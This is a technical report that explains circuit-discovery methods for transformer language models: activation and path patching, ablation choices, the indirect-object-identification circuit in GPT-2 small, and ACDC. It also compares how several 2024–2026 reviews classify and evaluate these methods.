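# Circuit-discovery methods in mechanistic interpretability: what the reviews cover and how the methods compare

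## What a circuit is and how an experiment finds one

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network by working out the computation inside it. Most parts of a language model may matter little for any one behaviour, which can be as narrow as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers call the parts that do matter a circuit, and the search for them circuit discovery.

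A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computational graph. It consists of the components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim are responsible for a given behaviour. The evidence comes mostly from interventions, in which a researcher changes a component's output while the model is running and measures the effect on the model's answer.

### Drawing a transformer as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reads text as a row of tokens (words or fragments of words). It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Between input and output the model keeps one vector per token position, and each layer updates that vector by addition. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*,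 write the update as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and f(l) is what its feed-forward block contributes. Much of the literature calls that block an MLP (multilayer perceptron) and the running sum the residual stream.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position it forms a query, compares the query with a key from that position and from every earlier one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and writes the sum into the stream. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from (what it "attends" to), and values determine what information it takes. An MLP block acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a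 matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Since every component only adds to the stream, the input to a head in layer 9 is a plain sum: the token's embedding plus the separate output of every head and MLP block in the layers before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what follows from this. Multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights", which describe how much of the early layer's output the later layer picks up, however many layers lie between them. They also showed that the heads of one layer contribute independently, so that each head can count as a unit of its own. (Their algebra sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it.)

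The graph's nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, together with the input embedding and the output logits. An edge runs from each node to every later one, so edges can skip layers. Deleting an edge removes one node's output from the input to one later node, while the other later nodes still receive it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

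Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into the nodes and edges of this graph. They can split each head's input into query, key and value, divide the MLP blocks into neurons, or use a separate node for every token position. Each choice gives a different set of possible circuits.

### From curve detectors to a circuit for names

The word "circuit" came into this literature from work on vision. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them, where a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's neuron activations. Its examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with families of neurons that respond to curved boundaries, each neuron to one orientation. The weights feeding such a neuron from earlier curve detectors are strongly positive along the shape of the curve. When the researchers set weights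 by hand to match their understanding of the mechanism, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They called their general claims speculative, including the claim that analogous circuits form across different models.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language by studying transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They found induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Suppose "Mr Dursley" has occurred once and the text reaches "Mr D" again. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". An induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "urs" and raises its score as the next token. The mechanism needs both heads, so the circuit consists of the two heads and the edge between them.

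Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, then studied a full pretrained model, GPT-2 small, on a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Their nodes were attention heads at token positions, which they acknowledged were coarser than the features of *Zoom In*. They scored answers by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same model and task as a test bed, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it requires the correct name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

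A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven groups, that together do roughly this. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
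| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
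| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies by head | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads are central to the mechanism, and Wang and colleagues found that they pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position. The researchers could change one signal without changing the other by replacing the heads' outputs with those from sentences with other names or a swapped order. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, an unrelated or an inverted name. Position therefore had more than twice the effect of identity.

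If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Inserting "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt increased how often GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while inserting a sentence that repeated John did not cause a similar increase. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

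Run on its own, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The explanation is still incomplete, which matters because later work judges automatic methods by whether they recover this circuit. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLP blocks, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the behaviour. They discovered the backup heads only because removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by just 5%, an effect known as self-repair. They counted eight backup heads using a 2% effect cut-off, which they described as arbitrary.

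### Activation patching

The basic experiment behind such findings is activation patching. It uses two prompts, an original and a similar counterfactual that differs in a detail that usually changes the correct answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the other while replacing one component's activation with the saved value. The model recomputes everything downstream of that component, and the change in output measures the component's influence.

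The size of that change is the indirect effect. For a component c, an original prompt x, a counterfactual x′ and a metric m such as the logit difference,

IE(c) = m(x, with c set to its value on x′) − m(x)

averaged over many prompt pairs. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias, asking how much of the effect of a gendered edit to the input flows through a given neuron or head. Its formula divides the two outputs and subtracts 1, where work with logit differences usually subtracts one output from the other.

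Patching can go in two directions. Noising inserts counterfactual activations into a run on the original prompt and shows which components the model needs to keep its answer. Denoising inserts original activations into a run on the counterfactual prompt and shows which components are enough to restore the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy case to show that the two can find different components. Suppose component C produces the answer only if both A and B work. Noising any of the three breaks the answer, so noising finds them all. Denoising A or B alone does not restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C.

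Now suppose C needs only one of A and B. Noising A alone has no effect because B still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A late head that depends on an early one resembles the first case, and the backup name movers resemble the second.

Ordinary patching tests nodes in the graph. A patched component affects everything after it, so the result does not show whether one head acts on another directly or through a third. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to test edges instead. It changes what one chosen receiver gets from a component and holds the other heads at their original values while computing that change. Working backwards from the output, they first found the name movers, which change the logits directly. They then found that the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, and they continued in this way back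 to the previous-token heads.

#### What to put in a component's place

Noising is one form of ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a reference value to remove the component's contribution. Four choices of reference value are common.

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0. Later components may depend on its usual average level, though, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way.
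- **Mean ablation** uses the average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice.
- **Counterfactual ablation**, also known as resample ablation or interchange intervention, uses the component's value on another prompt.
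- **Optimal ablation** uses a learned constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposed training the constant by gradient descent so that the model's performance suffers as little as possible, on the reasoning that any damage left over reflects the missing component more than a badly chosen replacement.

Conmy and colleagues prefer counterfactual values, citing the argument that zeros and means push the network into states it would never reach by itself. However, a counterfactual removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that encode that the answer should be a country. In IOI, replacing all the names finds the broadest set of components, while swapping the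 order of the first two names isolates those that track position.

The choice of counterfactual therefore affects what the experiment tests. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) go further, saying that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

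#### One experiment with invented numbers

Changing the second "John" to "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John gives a counterfactual: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer changes to "John", and the grammar stays the same. Suppose the metric, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is 4.0 on the original and −4.0 on the counterfactual (every number in this example is invented). The researcher saves the activations from the counterfactual run, then repeats the original run four times, each time replacing one head's output with its saved value.

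| Head patched (invented values) | Logit difference after patching | Indirect effect | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name mover | 2.0 | −2.0 | 25% |
| An S-inhibition head | 2.4 | −1.6 | 20% |
| A negative name mover | 5.2 | +1.2 | −15% |
| An unrelated head | 3.92 | −0.08 | 1% |

The last column divides each effect by −8.0, the full change from the original to the counterfactual. A value of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it reversed the answer completely. After patching, the S-inhibition head carries a signal to avoid "Mary", so the name movers attend less to "Mary" and the score falls. The patched negative name mover pushes down "John" instead of "Mary", so the score rises.

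Denoising the same S-inhibition head means running the model on the counterfactual prompt and inserting the head's output from the original prompt. The denoising effect can differ from the noising effect. For example, the score might rise from −4.0 to −3.2, an effect of 0.8, which is half the size of the noising effect.

### Scoring, then selecting

Most discovery methods first give each node or edge a score, such as its indirect effect or an estimate of it, and then select a subset, often everything above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest scorers. With the invented scores, keeping every head whose effect is larger than 0.5 in either direction retains the name mover, the S-inhibition head and the negative name mover. Keeping only heads that push the model toward the right answer drops the negative name mover. Mueller and colleagues consider both rules legitimate. The first suits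 someone who wants the whole mechanism, and the second suits someone who wants the parts that support good performance.

Scoring is the stage that takes the most computation. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges separately takes 32,000 runs of the model for every pair of prompts, and larger models have far more edges. Scoring components one at a time can also miss important ones, because a component with a working backup can look unimportant. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to recover the IOI circuit by denoising single heads over 500 prompts, using the same swap of the second name as in the example above. They counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. With logit difference as the metric, the procedure found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name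 movers, the heads that write the answer. They concluded that recovering the full circuit had taken both path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

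## What the main reviews cover and how they classify the methods

Since the IOI study, researchers have published many automatic methods for finding circuits, and at least eight reviews of mechanistic interpretability from 2024 to 2026 discuss them. The reviews classify the methods by different principles, so two alternative methods for the same task can appear in different chapters.

All of these reviews also cover other subjects, such as probing, which means training a classifier to detect a property in a model's activations. One arXiv search for a review of circuit discovery alone returned eight results, and none was such a review, though a single query could easily miss one. The closest match was *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that runs thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms through one workflow, stores their scores in the same format, and includes six diagnostics for judging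 the circuits. By comparison, Rai and colleagues describe four methods in their account of how researchers automated the search for circuits.

### How the reviewers arrange the field

Two reviews from 2024 discuss techniques one by one: Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, and a primer by Ferrando and colleagues on the inner workings of transformer language models. Rai and colleagues compared both with their own survey. They say that Bereska and Gavves concentrate on applications to AI safety and discuss future research at length, while Ferrando and colleagues give little space to applications or future work. Rai and colleagues made the comparison to explain why the field needed another survey, so it may be a little unfair to the other two.

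The survey by Rai and colleagues, revised in October 2025, is for beginners such as new doctoral students. It is organized by research question, following the three objects of study in *Zoom In*: features, circuits and universality (whether the same features and circuits form in different models). It gives a workflow for each object and presents the techniques as tools for particular steps. Of its 35 pages, about three set out the workflow for circuits and two more cover what circuit studies have found. Rai and colleagues define circuit studies broadly, including any search for pathways that connect components or features, as well as work on what one attention head does across many tasks.

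*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) classifies studies by mediator, the unit whose causal effect the researcher measures. A mediator is a part of the network on the causal path from input to output. It can be the output of a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in activation space that matches no single neuron. A separate part of the survey classifies the methods for searching among mediators. The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2024 and then in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026.

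The choice of mediator involves a trade-off. Researchers can test neurons one at a time without adding anything to the model, but n neurons have 2^n possible subsets, far too many to test. Directions often correspond better to concepts a person would recognise, but finding them requires training an extra module, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders only detect correlations. An autoencoder can find a pattern that the model never uses, so researchers need interventions to show that a feature affects the output. They describe circuit discovery as a way to get this causal evidence.

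*Bridging the Black Box* (Somvanshi et al., *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2026) uses three levels of abstraction, with circuits between single neurons and whole algorithms. It aims for a high-level synthesis and deliberately does not go through the techniques one by one.

In *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (*Findings of ACL 2026*), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues start from how engineers might use interpretability results. They argue that earlier surveys blur the difference between tools for diagnosing a model and tools for changing it. They separate "localizing" methods, which find the parts responsible for a behaviour, from "steering" methods, which alter those parts. Circuit discovery is one of six kinds of localizing method and takes up about four of the survey's roughly 50 pages. The survey also lists more than 200 papers, tagged by the methods they use.

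Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, take most of their examples from audio and images. They sort methods into four groups, in the order a researcher would use them. The researcher looks at activations (representation visualization), separates them into single concepts (representation disentanglement), tests which ones matter (causal intervention) and traces the connections between them (circuit tracking). They demonstrate causal intervention on a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. The network correctly labels a recording of rain. When they replace the output of the first block's feed-forward module with its output on a recording of a vacuum cleaner, the logit for "vacuum cleaner" rises from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changes its answer.

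*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is organised around the field's unsolved problems. Apollo Research compiled it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences from the views of 29 authors, who do not necessarily each agree with all of it. Its case study on circuit discovery takes up less than two of its 36 pages but contains the most pointed criticism of these methods in any of the reviews. Its authors include two developers of these methods: Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC (which removes edges one after another), and Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching (a faster way to estimate the effects of patching).

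The table covers the six reviews with versions from 2025 or 2026.

| Review | Organising principle | Circuit methods covered | How it compares methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Research question: features, circuits, universality | Path patching, ACDC, attribution patching, EAP, EAP-IG | In words; no scores side by side |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Open problems | Activation patching, attribution patching, ACDC, integrated gradients | Problems the methods share; no scores side by side in the case study |
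| Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues | Causal unit, then search method | Circuit discovery as a causal method | Pros and cons of each unit |
| Somvanshi and colleagues | Neurons, circuits, algorithms | Activation patching, causal tracing | Behavioural, counterfactual and causal perspectives |
| Zhang and colleagues | Locating, steering, improving | Circuit discovery as one of six localizing methods | Formula, applicable objects and scope of each method |
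| Cirillo and colleagues | Stage of an investigation | ACDC and EAP, with attribution patching in another group | In words, with worked examples; no scores side by side |

### One step out of five

Sharkey and colleagues chose circuit discovery as a case study because it is the closest thing the field has to a standard procedure. They divide it into five steps.

1. Choose a task that the model can perform and a dataset of examples.
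2. Draw the network as a graph, which means deciding what counts as a node.
3. Separate the nodes and edges that matter for the task from those that do not.
4. Work out what each remaining part does, by forming hypotheses and testing them.
5. Check the finished circuit against the full model.

Rai and colleagues describe almost the same five steps. They add to step 1 that the model should perform the task well, because poor performance suggests that there may be no clear mechanism to find. The two reviews differ mainly in vocabulary. Sharkey and colleagues call the whole procedure "circuit discovery", whereas Rai and colleagues call step 3 "localization". In this report, "circuit discovery" means only step 3, which the methods in the following sections carry out.

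Sharkey and colleagues note that automatic methods like ACDC identify a circuit as a subgraph but do not describe what its parts do. Describing them is much less routine. Researchers guess by intuition what a component does, design an experiment to test each guess, and usually publish only the explanation their experiments supported.

Head 9.9 in the IOI circuit is an example of how researchers work out what a component does. Rai and colleagues recount that the researchers saw the head attend to "Mary" and guessed that it copied names. To test this, they computed what the head would write if it attended perfectly to a name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for name movers such as 9.9, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A method that only listed head 9.9 as important would not have shown that it copies names.

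### Where attribution patching belongs

Reviewers put attribution patching under different headings. It estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass instead of a separate run for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to edges.

Rai and colleagues classify ACDC and EAP as intervention-based methods and group them by their shared purpose, automating localization. They present each new method as a fix for a problem with an earlier one. Patching by hand was slow, so Conmy and colleagues automated it with ACDC. ACDC still took a lot of compute because it needs a new run at every step, so other researchers turned to attribution patching and EAP. Both rely on gradients, which can vanish even where a component matters, and EAP-IG addresses that problem.

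Cirillo and colleagues class attribution patching as causal intervention, along with activation patching, and EAP as circuit tracking, along with ACDC. They distinguish the two categories because causal intervention checks components independently, while circuit tracking applies interventions repeatedly to build up a circuit.

That reason applies to ACDC, where each decision depends on the edges already removed, but not to EAP. By their own description, EAP computes every score by attribution patching, sorts the scores and keeps the highest ones, so it checks edges just as independently as attribution patching checks components. The difference is that EAP then selects a subgraph, as would anyone who ran attribution patching on attention heads and kept the top twenty.

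Cirillo and colleagues illustrate EAP with a six-layer network that reconstructs images. They estimate how much the network's error would change if they set each layer's output to zero, then keep the three layers with the highest scores (0.00058, 0.00059 and 0.00089) as the circuit. In the graphs that transformer researchers usually draw, those layers would be nodes, and the calculation would be attribution patching. Cirillo and colleagues instead define an edge as the activation that passes from one operation to the next, which makes a layer's output an edge. The disagreement over how to classify EAP therefore comes partly from different definitions of an edge.

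Zhang and colleagues give causal attribution, gradient detection and circuit discovery a section each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) could go in any of the three, since it uses gradients to estimate causal effects in order to find a circuit. They cite the EAP paper as an example of causal mediation analysis when they introduce the residual stream. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues handle this overlap more neatly by treating the unit and the search method as separate choices. Attribution patching on heads and on edges can then count as one search method applied to two kinds of unit.

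It is also unclear whether attribution patching is an intervention, because it never runs the model with a replaced activation. It estimates the effect of the replacement by assuming that the output changes linearly with the activation. Sharkey and colleagues therefore describe it as a way to shortlist components for testing with real interventions, and they leave open whether its estimates are good enough. A reader who finds it listed under "causal intervention" could easily assume that its estimates are measured effects.

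### What the reviewers say makes comparison hard

Rai et al., Sharkey et al. and Cirillo et al. all discuss circuit discovery, but none of them compares two methods' scores on the same task. Readers can learn from these reviews that EAP is faster than ACDC and that its scores are approximate, but not how much less accurate it is. The reviewers give several reasons why such comparisons are hard.

#### No shared metrics

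Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundation, which makes progress hard to measure. They repeat this criticism in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. Rai and colleagues also warn that ad hoc evaluation can make comparisons inconsistent.

Two papers can report the same metric for similar circuits and still not have comparable numbers. Researchers commonly report faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Sharkey and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Miller and colleagues in which the measured faithfulness depended on how the researchers implemented the ablation. *MIB* addresses this problem by using the same models, tasks and metrics for every method.

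#### Few tasks and small models

Rai and colleagues list seven well-known circuits and the models that contain them.

| Behaviour | Size of the circuit | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 2 attention heads | Two-layer toy model, GPT-2 small |
| Indirect object identification | 26 attention heads | GPT-2 small |
| Completing argument names in code documentation | Not given | Four-layer toy model |
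| Choosing an end year later than the start year | 8 attention heads, 4 MLP blocks | GPT-2 small |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun for a profession | 21 attention heads and MLP blocks | GPT-2 small |
| Matching a verb to its subject | Fewer than 100 sparse-autoencoder features | Pythia-70M |
| Arithmetic | 6 to 20 attention heads per operation, plus all MLP blocks | Llama3-8B |

The list is not exhaustive, as they acknowledge, and they mention one study of a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. But four of the seven rows are for GPT-2 small. Critics call this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

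Sharkey and colleagues put the criticism more sharply, arguing that researchers picked these tasks because they were easy to define and study, so the successes give a misleading idea of how hard it would be to find a circuit for an arbitrary behaviour. They report that attempts at less convenient behaviours have gone less well. The narrow choice of tasks also affects comparisons between methods, because if developers both refine and compare their methods on IOI, the winner may simply be the method that suits IOI best.

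#### Dependence on the dataset

Three of the reviews raise this problem, but they describe different versions of it. Cirillo and colleagues focus on the inputs. A component that matters for one set of prompts may have almost no effect on another, so the same method can return a different circuit when the researcher changes the prompts. They add that a small change to the cut-off score can also alter the circuit's structure.

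Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding by Miller's team that performance varied widely between examples in a single dataset, so a circuit could match the model well on average but badly on individual prompts. Sharkey's team attributes this to step 1 of the procedure, where people decide what counts as a task, because the network may not divide up its work in the same way. For example, GPT-2 small may not treat all 15 IOI templates alike, even though they look like one task to a linguist. Sharkey's team suggests that researchers might do better to learn the division into tasks from the model itself.

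Rai and colleagues also cite work in which circuits generalised poorly to adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make a circuit fail. A method could score well on average over ordinary prompts and still find circuits with this weakness.

#### Unclear units

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues say that researchers often discuss mechanisms without specifying the causal units that make them up. As a result, the sizes of the seven circuits in the table are hard to compare. One circuit has 26 attention heads and another has fewer than 100 features, but there is no way to convert heads into features to determine which circuit is smaller. Even within GPT-2 small, node counts depend on how researchers treat MLP blocks and token positions.

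Sharkey and colleagues suggest that the choice of units may be the most important weakness. Even an ideal search method would return a poor explanation if the units were poor. A single attention head can take part in several unrelated computations, so a circuit made of heads may include a head for only a fraction of what it does. Features from sparse autoencoders are meant to fix this, but Sharkey and colleagues consider them an imperfect way to divide a network too.

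#### No ground truth

Nobody knows the true circuit for a behaviour in an ordinary trained model. Even the IOI circuit, a common substitute, is incomplete.

Researchers can test a discovery method on a model whose circuit is known in advance. Rai and colleagues describe Tracr, a tool that converts a human-readable program into transformer weights, so that a researcher can check whether the method recovers the program. Conmy's team tested ACDC on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues mention an alternative called interchange intervention training, which trains a conventional network to follow a chosen causal structure. Rai's team doubts how far such results apply to networks that learned from data, because these may not be organised like a compiled program. Tests on known circuits are therefore better at exposing a faulty method than at showing that a method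 works more generally.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that discovery methods also struggle with negative and backup heads. Two methods can disagree about whether such heads belong in a circuit, and there is no ground truth for a benchmark to score them against.

Researchers can address some of these obstacles with a benchmark that fixes the metrics, tasks and datasets, which makes results comparable even if others would have chosen differently. But a benchmark cannot supply the true circuit of a trained model or show that heads or features are the right units. Benchmark results can therefore rank methods on an agreed measure of quality without establishing that the top-ranked method found the mechanism the model uses.

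### Four groups of methods

The reviews do not share a classification that groups competing methods together, but their disagreements suggest a workable one, based for most methods on how they determine what belongs in the circuit.

Removal methods, such as ACDC, delete edges one at a time and check the output after each deletion. Gradient methods estimate the importance of all edges at once and keep those with the best scores. Attribution patching, EAP and EAP-IG are gradient methods, whether they score heads or edges and whether or not a reviewer calls them interventions.

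Mask learning trains a number for each component, and these numbers determine which components stay in the circuit. The reviews give this group of methods the least attention. When Sharkey and colleagues summarise how researchers find a task's subgraph, they name activation patching and integrated gradients but not mask learning. Rai and colleagues cite Edge Pruning, a leading mask-learning method, only as the source of the word "sparsity". *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers how models develop during training, gives a fuller description of a related method called circuit probing. This method trains a mask of zeros and ones over the model's weights to find the smallest subnetwork that can compute an intermediate quantity the researcher suspects the model uses.

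Feature-level circuits differ from the rest by using finer nodes, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, in place of attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers must also choose how to select among these nodes, so the group overlaps with the others. For example, Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features in 2024 and selected the features with integrated gradients, the same technique that EAP-IG applies to edges. Feature-level circuits still need separate treatment because errors in the autoencoder affect the result before selection begins.

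## Removing connections one at a time

ACDC automates a search that researchers used to run by hand with path patching, so the two methods share most of their logic.

### Path patching by hand

Wang and colleagues ran the model four times to test one connection in the IOI circuit, from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver).

1. Run the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Do the same with a counterfactual prompt. For IOI, this was the same sentence with three unrelated names.
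3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender set to its counterfactual value and every other attention head frozen at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference is the score.

Freezing in step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. But Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute, so a "direct" connection in their results can include a route through an MLP. They averaged each score over more than 200 prompt pairs.

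In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used the technique on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should continue with 18 or higher. They started at the logits and found direct connections from head 9.1 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. They then looked for nodes that act through MLP 11, then MLP 10, and so on down the layers. MLP 10 relied mostly on MLPs 8 and 9, and tracing back from MLP 8 led them to the heads that pick out the start year. At every step, a person had to read the results and choose the next receiver.

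Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths through the network. They copy parts of the graph until each path has its own copy of the input. For example, a network with two layers, f0 and f1, that both add to the residual stream computes

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times on the right, once for each path. To test the claim that f1 doesn't use f0's output, a researcher replaces only the x inside f0 in the term f1(f0(x) + …) with a counterfactual input. If the claim is true, the model's output stays the same.

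A researcher can also test a whole explanation at once by listing the paths that matter and feeding the counterfactual into all the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction heads this way in a two-layer model. A score of 0% means an explanation is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means it gives the same loss as the full model on every example. The standard explanation scored 28.2%. They then studied where it failed and added paths, which raised the score to 73.5%. They proposed that one of the two induction heads also raises the score of tokens simply because they have appeared before.

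A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. For example, if a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, a list containing any majority of them will get a perfect score, even if it omits the rest.

### ACDC step by step

Path patching tests an explanation that a researcher already has, while ACDC starts with the whole graph and tries to remove each edge in turn. To remove an edge, ACDC gives the receiving node the sender's value from the counterfactual prompt.

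Conmy and colleagues judge each removal by its effect on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the full model gives token t the probability P(t) and the subgraph gives it Q(t), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. With only two tokens, a full model at 80% and 20% and a subgraph at 60% and 40% would have a divergence of about 0.09. ACDC averages this over all the prompts.

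The procedure needs a graph G, a set of prompts with their counterfactuals, and a threshold τ.

```
H = G
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
    for each node w with an edge into v:
        H_new = H without the edge w → v
        if KL(G, H_new) − KL(G, H) < τ:
            H = H_new
return H
```

ACDC searches backwards from the model's output, so it tests a node's outgoing edges before its incoming ones. If a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too.

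The graph below has an input, an early head A, a later head B and an output, joined by five edges. It omits the direct edge from input to output for simplicity. The threshold is 0.10, and the divergences are invented.

| Edge tried | KL before | KL without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Remove |
| A → B | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.62 | Keep |
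| Input → B | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Remove |
| Input → A | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Keep |

The remaining circuit is the chain input → A → B → output, with a divergence of 0.08 from the full model. The last trial has a large effect because the chain is by then the only route left, so cutting it would give exactly the output for the counterfactual prompt.

#### The threshold

A threshold of 0.04 would also keep the edge from the input to B, because removing it adds 0.05 to the divergence. A threshold of 0.70 would leave only B → output, which would carry nothing from the original prompt. ACDC would keep that edge and remove A → output as before, but it would also remove A → B, raising the divergence to 0.65. It would then remove the edge from the input to B, because doing so would raise the divergence by only 0.30, to 0.95.

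Each of those removals passed the test, but together they destroyed the behaviour. This can happen because ACDC compares each trial with the current subgraph, so small losses add up. In their CircuitKIT paper, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe ACDC's rule as keeping the metric within a tolerance of the full model's value, which would be stricter than the rule Conmy and colleagues published.

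On IOI, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 and recovered nine heads, all among the 26 that researchers had found by hand. The nine did not include the negative name movers, which a search that rewards task performance tends to discard. At a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and recovered negative name movers, along with several heads that the IOI study had not reported.

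#### The visiting order

The backward search does not determine which of a node's incoming edges to try first. Conmy and colleagues usually went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower. When the task was to continue repeated sequences, they got better results by going through the heads in the opposite order.

The order in which connections are tested matters most when two components can do the same job. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads could do the task alone, and ACDC removed the one it tested first and kept the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that small differences in the prompts can also change which component is kept, even when the order is fixed.

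#### The cost

ACDC tries removing each edge once, so it needs as many forward passes as patching every edge separately. The trials are hard to run in parallel because each one starts from the result of the last. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a model with ten times as many heads and MLP blocks would need about a hundred times as many trials, each on a larger model.

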